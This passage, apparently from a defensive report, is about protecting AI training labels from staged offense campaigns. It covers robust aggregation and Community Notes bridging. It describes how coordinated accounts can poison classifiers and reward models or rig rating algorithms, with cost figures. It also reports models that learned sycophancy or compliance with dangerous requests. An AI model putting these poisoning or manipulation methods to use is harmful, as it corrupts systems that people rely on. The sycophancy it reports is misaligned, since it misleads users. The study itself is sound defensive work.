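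The guarantee also does little to protect posts that contain a rare word. It limits the average loss across all selected items, so if one post in 1,000 mentions marigolds, the system could misjudge all of those posts without noticeably changing the average. A bloc that judged everything else honestly would still belong to the reliable cluster. The operator would have to check posts about marigolds specifically, and a few dozen might be enough to show which side was right.

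That check relies on the operator understanding the word. The theorem defines reliable raters as people whose judgments broadly match the operator's own, and assumes their mistakes are independent. If a new slur is known only to its targets and the people who use it, an operator who has never heard of it will treat the raters who recognize it as unreliable.

### Sincere groups also coordinate

A study of X (formerly Twitter) shows that coordination reveals little about a group's honesty. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023. They compared the hashtags, links, words and images each account posted and the accounts it retweeted, then kept only the most similar pairs. This left 11 groups with 541 accounts in total.

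The researchers then examined 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted. They judged 12 to be misleading, all spread by three groups. Most of the other groups were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. One group posted identical text calling for restraint, taken from a public campaign by a Quaker lobbying organization. A detector that looked for copied wording would have treated it like any other copy-and-paste campaign.

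Hostile language was no better a guide to which groups spread misleading posts. The group with the most elevated toxicity scores spread none of the 12 misleading posts, while a group that amplified a fact-checking organization spread five and scored low for toxicity. Across the 11 groups, Elmas and colleagues found no significant correlation between toxicity and misleading posts, although 11 is too few to rule out a moderate one. They also probably undercounted misleading posts, because a language model screened the 191 posts and a researcher checked only those it flagged as misleading. They counted one group that copied and pasted a disputed claim as having no misleading posts, because its posts had too few retweets.

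Elmas and colleagues conclude that a platform should examine what a coordinated group is saying before it acts. For a disputed word, this means finding out whether it is a dog whistle, an expression that sounds ordinary to most people but has a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders. The speaker can claim the innocent meaning, so a racist who uses a dog whistle may defend it the same way a gardener would defend "marigold". Real dog whistles are common enough that a company can't assume every strange complaint is a hoax. ISD's 2026 study traced several of them from extremist forums to mainstream platforms.

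### Testing a disputed word

A company can first check how people used the word before the complaints began. Hostile uses of a real slur normally come before complaints about it. If complaints about "marigold" suddenly rise while its use stays the same, feigned hurt is a likely explanation. This test can miss a new dog whistle, such as "Skype", which had an innocent history until 4chan users gave it a second meaning in 2016. It can also mistake an innocent word for a slur if the attackers plant hostile posts before they complain. Records from the forums where a term may have started would help with the first error, but private groups leave no public record.

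Another test is whether people with no link to the organizers find the word offensive. The company could show ordinary sentences containing the word to a random sample of people without mentioning the controversy. Suppose 2 percent of people object to almost any sentence, and another 3 percent object because they know that "marigold" is a code word. A survey of 300 people would produce about 15 objections, compared with about 6 if the word had no hidden meaning, but a panel of 10 would usually produce none or one in either case.

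A dog whistle works because few outsiders understand it, and if only one person in 200 knows the code, even the larger survey would miss it. Asking members of the supposedly targeted group would help, though they may not know the code either. The opposite error becomes more likely once the campaign is in the news, because people with no connection to the hoaxers may be sincerely offended, or claim to be for fear of seeming prejudiced.

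The company can also check whether raters' objections depend on context. People who have noticed a new insult should object to "send the marigolds back where they came from" much more often than to "I planted marigolds along the path". A bloc that flags both equally often is probably targeting the word itself. But some established slurs offend people in almost any context, so sincere raters might also flag every use. And a careful bloc could pass the test by flagging only the hostile posts it had planted, which can be enough to poison a classifier.

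Evidence of planning is the most direct sign of staging. The organizers of Operation Google and the OK hoax explained their plans on a public forum. A company that finds a thread in which people agree to pretend that a word hurts them has good reason to distrust the complaints that follow. Finding no such thread proves little, since the next group may plan in a private chat. People who use a real dog whistle could also post a fake plan for a hoax to discredit anyone who complains about the dog whistle. Even a genuine plan shows only how the campaign began, and by 2019 some white supremacists were using the OK sign sincerely.

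Software can help trace a campaign to a forum, but not reliably enough to prove who was behind it. *TUBERAIDER* (Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for attributing coordinated attacks on YouTube videos to one of three sources: 4chan's /pol/ board, a pro-Trump Reddit community, and a set of Reddit communities for "incels", men who resent being unable to find a partner. The system finds a period with unusually many comments, then compares the words in those comments with 20 typical words from each source.

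In a test on 200 videos, the system correctly assigned 75 percent to one of the three sources or to "unrelated". It missed 40 percent of the videos from /pol/ and wrongly assigned about 7 percent of the others to that board. The correct answer was the community that had linked to the video, but a link does not prove that the community's members attacked it. Comment surges are also weak evidence on their own, because videos in the researchers' larger sample averaged 17.5 surges each.

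Even a 7 percent error rate would cause many false accusations if real campaigns were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 surges in complaints came from /pol/. At the test's error rates, the system would correctly flag 6 of them and wrongly attribute about 66 others to the board, so 92 percent of its accusations would be false. Saeed and colleagues warn that a false accusation could feed the conspiracy theories that motivate some attacks, and suggest using the system to alert human reviewers. It would probably do worse on feigned hurt, since people who pretend to be victims have good reason to avoid their own forum's slang. It couldn't analyze thumbs-down ratings, because they contain no words to compare.

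### Which mistake is worse

If a company ignores a real new slur, the people it targets keep seeing abuse, and the company may have told them that their complaints were fake. If it accepts a made-up one, it silences harmless speech and encourages people to suspect anyone who uses the word. It also rewards the hoaxers, who may then choose another word.

The balance depends heavily on how many innocent uses the word has. Let p be the chance that the word has become a real slur, H the number of hostile posts a filter would hide each week, and F the number of harmless posts it would hide. Let k be the harm done by leaving up one hostile post, relative to the harm of hiding one harmless post. If planted insults hurt nobody, blocking is worthwhile when

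p × H × k > F.

At a 50 percent chance that the word is a real slur, the minimum k varies enormously:

| Filter | Harmless posts hidden (F) | Hostile posts hidden (H) | Minimum k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every use of "marigold" | 10,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Uses context, with some mistakes | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Blocks every use of a newly invented word | 5 | 50 | 0.2 |

Blocking an invented word on weak evidence is reasonable, because hardly anyone has an innocent use for it. A company should demand much stronger evidence before blocking an ordinary word outright, but it can remove openly hostile posts that contain the word without deciding whether the word is a slur. Removing those posts also makes sense during a suspected hoax, because planted insults can hurt people who read them.

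Training on a label also calls for more certainty than removing a post, because a moderator can restore a post the next day, while a wrong label may affect a model for months. If reviewers need four weeks to investigate "marigold", they can keep removing hostile posts and leave the disputed labels out of training until they finish. If the word is a real slur, the classifier would be slower to learn it. If it missed a fifth of the 50 hostile posts each week in the meantime, that would be 40 posts over the four weeks, which readers could report individually.

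## Rater diversity and aggregation that resists a bloc

A company that can't tell whether a group of raters is sincere can still limit a bloc's influence through its choice of whom to ask and how to combine their answers. But these choices also determine whether the company hears from the people a real slur targets, and a rule that keeps out a bloc can easily keep out those people too.

### How judgments vary with identity and beliefs

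In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive 15 social media posts were, then asked about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find those five less offensive (correlation of −0.51), as did more conservative raters (−0.37). Raters who believed more strongly that hate speech harms its targets tended to find them more offensive (0.45). Race mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale and white raters 3.59.

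The pattern changed with the type of text. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives found posts in African American English more offensive than liberals did. They were also more likely to rate such posts as racist if the posts contained a reclaimed form of the N-word. Since neither group was stricter on every type of text, a pool of raters that leaned conservative would make different mistakes from one that leaned liberal.

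Classifiers can pick up these leanings. Perspective's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this analysis a pilot study.

Most data sets have too few raters per item to show such differences clearly. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google recruited 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. The majority disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34 percent of the conversations. The expert considered 30 percent of all conversations unsafe when the majority considered them safe, and the reverse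 happened in only 4 percent.

In one of the conversations, a tester suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the tester returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Overall, 61 of the 104 raters called it unsafe, but Google had balanced the pool by race. If 80 percent of the raters had been White and 20 percent Black, the same rates would have meant that only 43 percent called it unsafe, and a majority vote would have let the answer pass.

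Demographic categories are still a rough guide to how raters will judge content. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found that age groups differed statistically significantly in how harmful they rated the images to themselves. But even for the two generations furthest apart, the chance that the younger rater gave the higher score was 0.503, barely above even.

People in the same group also disagree with one another. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, but within each group the researchers compared, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.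 A company that wants to know what a group thinks therefore needs a fairly large panel of its members rather than one or two.

### Letting developers choose a jury

A developer who trains on majority votes has chosen whose judgments count, perhaps without noticing. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the choice explicit. The developer specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black. For each new text, the system then follows four steps:

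1. Predict how every annotator in the training data would score the text, based on the labels they gave earlier and the groups they belong to.
2. Draw many random juries that fit the specification.
3. Average the predicted scores within each jury.
4. Report the median of those averages.

The data set contained 107,620 comments, each labeled by five of 17,280 annotators. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model, which gives one answer for everybody.

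Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the data set's mix of annotators would have supplied. These juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. This shows that the choice of raters has practical consequences, although it does not show that the new classifications were better, since there was no agreed right answer.

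Reserving jury seats for a group can strengthen a bloc within it, and jury learning was not a defense against blocs. Suppose 30 of a data set's 1,000 annotators belong to a certain group, and 15 of those 30 are members of the marigold bloc. Bloc members score every marigold post 4, and everyone else scores it 0. In juries drawn from all 1,000 annotators, the average score would be 0.06. If the developer reserves four of the 12 seats for the group, a typical jury includes two bloc members and its average is 0.67. With six reserved seats, the average is 1, the researchers' threshold between harmless and toxic.

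Taking the median across juries protects against unusual juries, but Gordon and colleagues note that it works less well against errors that affect most jurors. A bloc that supplies half of a group's annotators would appear in nearly every jury, so the median would not help against it.

### Means, medians and small panels

The simplest defense is to combine scores in a way that ignores extremes. Suppose 20 honest raters score "marigold" 1 out of 10 for offensiveness and some colluders score it 10:

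| Colluders | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 19 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 21 | 5.6 | 10 |

Each colluder raises the mean a little, but the median does not move until colluders are as numerous as honest raters, and then it jumps. The median also gives raters no reason to exaggerate, because a score of 10 raises it no more than a 2 would if both are above it.

The median is less stable when honest raters disagree. If the 20 honest raters split evenly among scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, six colluders would raise the median from 2.5 to 3 and the mean from 2.5 to 4.2. As long as the colluders are outnumbered, they can move the median only within the range of honest scores, but that may be enough to push a borderline word across a threshold.

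A company that wants to hear from minorities may calculate a separate median for each group. Each panel is then small, and a few people can capture it. If five infiltrators join four honest members of a group, the fifth-highest of the nine scores is a 10, so the infiltrators control the group's median. Suppose there are five such panels with 45 raters in total, and everyone except the infiltrators gives a score of 1. The company's result depends on how it combines the panels:

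| Rule | Score for "marigold" |
|---|---|
| Median of all 45 raters | 1 |
| Mean of all 45 raters | 2 |
| Mean of the five group medians | 2.8 |
| Highest group median | 10 |

Averaging the group medians is worse than taking a plain mean of all the ratings, even though the first step uses a robust statistic, because the infiltrators are 11 percent of the raters but determine 20 percent of the result.

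Real panels can be this small. Homan and colleagues' pool of 252 raters included 10 who identified as Indigenous, so six infiltrators among those 10 would have formed a majority of the group. Raters reported their own demographic details, as they usually do in such studies. Checking those details would raise the same privacy problems as other proofs of identity.

Random selection and larger panels both help prevent an infiltrator majority. If 40 percent of the people who volunteer to represent a group are infiltrators, a random panel of nine has about a 27 percent chance of an infiltrator majority, and a panel of 45 has about a 9 percent chance. If only 20 percent are infiltrators, the risk for a panel of nine is about 2 percent. But the bloc will try to raise its share of the volunteers, which is easy if few real members of the group apply.

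### Bridging

Bridging means counting a judgment only when people who usually disagree both support it. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula at the center of the system:

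predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous a particular user is. The user's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's viewpoint, fₙ, are numbers that can be positive or negative, and the formula predicts a higher rating when they have the same sign. The remaining term, iₙ, is the support for the note that neither generous raters nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

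The algorithm fits all these numbers so that its predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. It uses no data on anyone's politics, but the viewpoint number usually corresponds to political orientation. X shows a note only if iₙ is above a threshold, typically 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that fₙ must be between −0.5 and 0.5, so that a strongly one-sided note can't qualify.

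A company could apply the same rule to the claim that a word is offensive. Raters would answer 1 if they agreed and 0 if they didn't. Suppose half the viewpoints are at −0.5 and half at 0.5, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3 for everyone. Finding iₙ and fₙ then amounts to drawing a straight line through the average answers on the two sides. Leaving out the penalty, the results are:

| Agreement at −0.5 | Agreement at 0.5 | iₙ | fₙ | Does the claim pass? |
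|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.2 | −1 | No |
| 60% | 60% | 0.3 | 0 | No |
| 100% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The first row stays the same whether 20 or 2,000 people on the left-hand side agree, because the line passes through the average on each side. A bloc whose members share a viewpoint therefore gains almost nothing from extra accounts. A bloc with accounts on both sides can do much more. If 10 honest raters on each side reject the marigold claim, 24 bloc accounts on each side would be enough to pass it.

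X has added checks to this core. According to Selvam and colleagues, a note now needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes the minimum is higher. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters and looks for accounts that rate together. In the January 2025 data, only 7.9 percent of 1.85 million notes had "helpful" status.

### Manipulating Community Notes

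Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, studied how a group could fake agreement across viewpoints. The Community Notes algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so accounts under common control can build opposing rating histories and then all support the same note. In a simulation with X's public data, 100 such accounts covered much of the range of real users' viewpoints.

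Fewer than 10 coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The researchers estimated that attacking one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining 10 accounts with verified phone numbers. But that few ratings could not have lifted any of the notes that raters had clearly rejected, those with scores below −0.05. A bloc would therefore have trouble passing a claim that honest people on both sides had already dismissed. It would have a better chance with an ambiguous word, or if it voted before many others had.

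The simulation covered only the core formula, without X's other safeguards. It also left out the honest users who would rate a note once it became visible, so a real attack would probably be harder. But the researchers searched for effective votes one at a time, and a better search might find attacks that need fewer votes.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who rated a note has a viewpoint of −0.5 and called it helpful. If someone at −1 then calls it unhelpful, the line through the ratings slopes steeply upward, which raises its height in the middle. In effect, an objection from one extreme counts as evidence that the other side would like the note.

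X responded by also calculating a score from the ratings of contributors it had asked to rate, and it blocks a note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. If a system asked a random 1 percent of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. On average, the system would ask only two of the 200 marigold accounts about any one claim. A company could use the same method for offensive words even without the bridging formula, because attackers could no longer choose what they rate.

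Suppressing a good note appears easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12 percent of raters consistently voted against notes they recognized as helpful, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. These raters did not need to coordinate. In other simulations, between 5 and 20 percent of raters could suppress specific helpful notes they targeted.

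The algorithm has a filter that removes raters whose votes often conflict with the final result. The filter worked when there were few bad raters, but when they made up about 12 percent of raters, they changed the final results and so began to look reliable, as happens in other reputation systems. Even with only honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40 percent of helpful notes unpublished in every realistic condition the researchers tried.

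Organized down-voting also happens on the real platform. The Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, described a case in Columbia Journalism Review. A note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy had been rated helpful within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost its status about a day later. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused this, but the Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

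This imbalance partly helps against manufactured offense, because bridging makes it difficult for attackers to get a claim approved. But people who use a real slur have an easier task, since they only have to stop others from recognizing it as a slur.

Bridging could also give more influence to better raters. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the current model gives all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology, and they propose a version that also accounts for rater quality. This should help against careless or openly hostile raters, but like other reputation systems, it might reward a bloc that rates honestly on every topic except the one it is targeting.

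### Why exaggeration pays

Bridging and medians limit what dishonest raters can do. A more ambitious aim is to give raters no reason to be dishonest. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

Ordinary preference training lets raters gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who slightly prefers answers that don't mention marigolds might honestly choose them in 55 of 100 comparisons. If the same person chooses them all 100 times, they lower the word's score as much as someone who hates it would.

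Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a numerical example that can be retold with two chatbot answers. Answer A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for detail, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for detail. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about detail. The developer picks the answer with the higher total satisfaction:

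| What the first rater reports | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | A |
| A dislike of detail | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | B |

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single rater who lies about their preferences can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, just as someone manufacturing offense pretends to dislike something harmless. The lie raises that rater's real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers a second rater's from 0.5 to 0.

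The researchers prove that any fully strategyproof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best possible result. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter ignores everyone else, and limiting the choice to two options may exclude every good one. With 26 raters, the company would achieve about 4 percent of the possible satisfaction in the worst case. No amount of extra data removes that worst case, although typical results may be much better.

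The researchers avoid this result by making assumptions about the problem. From each rater's comparisons, their method estimates how much that rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error. It then takes the median across raters for each feature and picks the behavior that does best under the most pessimistic values within the margins. If 20 raters are indifferent to marigolds and six report a value of −10, the average is −2.3 but the median is 0.

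A rater can still gain a little by lying under this method because the estimates are imprecise. The limit on that gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The method also loses some quality even when everyone is honest, because the median ignores how strongly people feel. That loss shrinks as the number of raters grows, provided each rater supplies enough comparisons.

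These assumptions fit a chatbot poorly. The method requires that satisfaction be a simple sum over known features and that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. But leaving marigolds off a list, for example, also makes the list shorter and less useful. Most users rate only a few answers, which leaves wide margins of error. The guarantee also covers only one rater who lies alone, and a bloc that outnumbered the honest raters would control the median.

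Strategyproofness removes the reward for exaggeration, but some members of a bloc may be reporting their real preferences, and better mathematics would not solve that problem. A rival company's employees who want a chatbot to stop mentioning Marigold really do prefer answers without the name, so the method would count their truthful ratings like any others.

### When only a minority recognizes the slur

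Suppose the six people who scored "marigold" 10 are the only raters the word insults, rather than colluders. The scores would be the same, with a mean of 3.1 and a median of 1, so any rule based only on scores has to treat the two cases alike. Rules that stop a bloc by discounting isolated groups therefore also discount the ratings of a minority that is the only group to recognize a slur against it.

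Bridging has the same problem. If an algorithm placed Black raters at −0.5 and White raters at 0.5, the lynching conversation would get an iₙ of (0.70 + 0.36) / 2 − 0.3 = 0.23, using the baseline from the earlier example, and the claim that it was unsafe would fail. A real system's viewpoint scale would probably reflect politics more than race, so the result would depend on how closely race and politics were related among its raters.

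Routine quality control can have a similar effect. To find unreliable raters, Homan and colleagues looked partly for those who disagreed with others unusually often, but they checked each suspect's answers by hand before removing anyone. Without that check, the filter could remove the few raters who understood a coded insult. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work. *PluriHarms* (2026), which presents a data set of people's judgments about harmful requests to AI systems, also found systematic disagreement and warns of the limits of training only on consensus.

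One proposal is to keep raters' disagreement in the training data. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than using majority votes did. But their raters were paid participants who had passed attention checks, and the experiment included no attackers. If a company kept every rating of "marigold", the bloc's six ratings would stay in the data, and 23 percent of the word's ratings would be "highly offensive".

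Giving the affected group its own vote, as jury learning allows, protects a minority better. In the lynching conversation, the affected group is obvious. With a disputed word, the attackers can choose which group it supposedly insults, and they will pick one they can impersonate or one with few members in the rater pool. The company can reduce this risk by inviting people at random from a pool it recruited before the dispute began. That works for large groups but not for one with only 10 members in the pool.

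A community could also choose a jury for its own space. Gordon and colleagues describe a news site whose members agree on the jury and give four of its seats to women for articles on women's rights. A mistake would then affect only that site. But people also encounter slurs elsewhere, and a small community is easier to infiltrate. A chatbot that uses one model for all its users also can't easily follow a different jury for each one.

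Using different rules for different decisions may be more practical. A high median in any one group could be enough to start an investigation, with the tests of sincerity described earlier. Training a classifier to flag the word everywhere would require support from several groups or clear evidence from the investigation. Five infiltrators could then get "marigold" investigated but not blocked, and a real minority's complaint would be investigated even if nobody else understood it.

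This arrangement burdens both the company and the minority. With five infiltrators on each panel of nine, the 200 accounts could control up to 40 panels and use each to start an investigation of a different harmless word. If a careful investigation took 10 hours, the company would have to do 400 hours of work. Members of a minority would have to wait for protection from a real slur until they had convinced investigators who might never have heard it used against anyone.

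## Tracing labels to their source, testing before release and undoing damage

An investigation into a disputed word can take weeks. By the time a company finds out that people staged the complaints about "marigold", it may already have trained several models on their labels. It then has to find those labels, work out which models learned from them and repair the damage. Good records make all of this much easier.

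### What to record about each label

Label provenance is the record of who gave a label, when, under what instructions and which models trained on it. A useful record might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous rater | Rater 48213 | Finding all of one account's labels |
| Time | June 3, 14:05 | Separating labels from before and during a campaign |
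| Recruitment channel | Public thumbs-down button | Comparing public votes with hired annotators' labels |
| Instructions | Guidelines, version 7 | Finding labels that a changed rule affected |
| Item shown | The sentence and the surrounding conversation | Judging the item again |
| Later decisions | Flag upheld, then reversed on appeal | Correcting the label |
| Models trained on it | Classifier 12, reward model 4 | Knowing which models to test or retrain |

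With these fields, the company could remove the labels that the 200 accounts gave to texts about marigolds after the campaign began and keep those accounts' honest work on other posts. If it had stored only texts and labels, it would have to either keep the campaign's labels or delete everyone's judgments about the word. A million records of 2 kilobytes each would take up only 2 gigabytes.

The instructions matter because a campaign may persuade the company to list "marigold" as a slur in its guidelines. Honest annotators would then give false labels. The company could find those labels by searching for the version of the guidelines the annotators used, but not by searching for suspicious accounts.

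Provenance records show where a label came from but not whether the rater was sincere. A member of the bloc and a bystander who sincerely believes the rumor about "marigold" might flag the same post on the same evening using the same button. Their records would differ only in the rater's number. The company still has to judge sincerity by other means, and it can then use the records to act on that judgment.

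These records also put privacy at risk. What people find offensive is related to their politics and their beliefs about race, so a long list of one person's labels can reveal views they never stated. A pseudonym is weak protection if the list includes private conversations. The company can store the key that links pseudonyms to accounts in a separate system and delete it after a fixed period, but it can't trace a campaign it discovers after that. Anthropic removes the link to user IDs before it uses feedback, which gives users more privacy but makes labels harder to trace.

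### Influence functions

Sometimes a company notices that a model behaves badly before it suspects any particular raters. It then has to work backward from the behavior to the labels. An influence function estimates how a model's errors on a small vetted set of examples would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −gᵥ · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

Here gᵢ measures how the error on label i changes with each of the model's parameters, and gᵥ measures the same for the error on the vetted set. H measures how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far one label can move the parameters. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the vetted examples.

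Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to find corrupted labels in a reward model's training data. They took 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and changed 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer answers or, in a separate test, 4.17 percent to favor flattering ones. Given a random changed label and a random unchanged one, the method rated the changed one more suspicious 80 percent of the time in the length test and 71 percent in the flattery test. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the other scoring methods they tried reached about 60 percent.

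They also ran the method on the original data, without changing any labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore a good way to choose labels for review, but automatically deleting everything it flags would remove many good labels.

For 100,000 comparisons, preparation took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. A vetted set of only 50 examples was enough, but it had to resemble the training data. For "marigold", the company could write 50 comparisons in which the answer containing the word is at least as good as the other. It would first have to suspect the word and decide that it was harmless.

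### Poison forensics

Single labels often have too little effect to measure, because poisoning usually works through many examples together. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore search for groups. Their method starts from one wrong output, such as a harmless post that a classifier has hidden:

1. Split the training examples into two groups according to how each example affects the model's parameters.
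2. Adjust a copy of the model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen one of the groups.
3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong output, treat that group as innocent and set it aside.
4. Split the remaining examples and repeat until no more can be set aside.

In tests on image recognition and malware detection, at least 98.4 percent of the examples the method blamed were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poisoned examples. A search took between 2 and 209 minutes. An ordinary influence function scored below 69 percent on both measures on a small image data set. On a large one, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

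The method looks much weaker on computer code. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, planted 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones in most of their tests of code-writing models. Shan and colleagues' method missed between 17 and 89 percent of the planted files. Gao and colleagues' own system, CodeTracer, missed at most 3 percent. CodeTracer has a language model describe the fault in a piece of code, retrieves the 500 most similar training files, and has the language model check each for the same fault. Tracing one fault took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

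Even a tiny false-alarm rate matters when few files are poisoned. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. Since only 20 files were poisoned, about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. Deleting 40 clean files would do little harm, but banning the people who wrote them would be unfair. Shan and colleagues also warn that tracing errors can lead to false accusations.

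In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the participants responsible for a wrong output when many people train a shared model without pooling their data. A company that holds all the labels can use provenance records to trace a bad label to an account.

Attackers could also abuse the tracing process. Gao and colleagues assume that users report faults honestly, and acknowledge that invented reports could mislead their system. Suppose a group that uses a real slur claims the word is harmless and complains that a classifier wrongly hides it. Tracing would correctly identify the honest labels that trained the classifier to hide the slur, and the company might delete them. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person briefly review each report first.

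### When removing the traced data does not help

Newer methods examine a language model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied an open model that had learned during preference training to obey some dangerous requests if they came with harmless formatting instructions. The researchers measured how training had changed the model's activity on such requests, then looked for preference pairs that pushed the activity in the same direction. Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behavior by 63 percent, and switching their labels reduced it by 78 percent. The method cost less than a tenth as much as the alternatives they tested. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise found that simple methods of this kind perform about as well as classical influence functions and run more than ten times faster.

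The same approach failed on a different behavior. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose rate of abandoning correct answers when a user objected rose from 12 to 32 percent during preference training, although the data contained no clear examples of this behavior. Removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs did not reduce the rate. In many pairs, a highly sycophantic model had written the preferred answer and a much less sycophantic one the rejected answer, so the difference between them was spread across the whole dataset.

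Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with the data that teach a model to act as an assistant. They tried to stop a model from telling users "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2 percent of the training documents contained that kind of phrase, yet removing the 10 percent that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing documents at random. The main exception was refusals, which did become less frequent when they removed the documents that seemed most responsible for them.

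Tracing worked much better when Rosser and Lee planted the bad data themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats and had each method choose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method | Share of bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | n/a | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
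| Probe of internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

The influence function was also the most expensive method, taking about two hours on eight high-end processors.

The marigold campaign resembles the planted advice more than the sycophancy, because its labels all concern one word. A simple text search would find most of them. A language model could probably also flag the label "offensive" as wrong for "I planted marigolds along the path". It would have more difficulty catching hostile posts whose labels are correct, or votes for a good answer that leaves marigolds out. If a company let a poisoned chatbot write answers for the next round of preference training, the avoidance of marigolds might also spread through pairs that a search for the word would miss.

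AI companies trace problems to their data. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain data sets had caused Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as fact.

### Testing labels before training

A company can also test labels before a model learns from them. Nelson and colleagues proposed such a test, called Reject On Negative Impact, along with their attacks on the SpamBayes filter. They trained a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspicious message, and counted the filter's mistakes on 50 other messages. They repeated this five times with different samples and rejected the message if it made the filter much worse on average.

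On average, each dictionary-attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while each ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more such errors. A threshold between the two caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages screened. The defense failed against focused attacks because they harm one future message and may not visibly affect the test messages.

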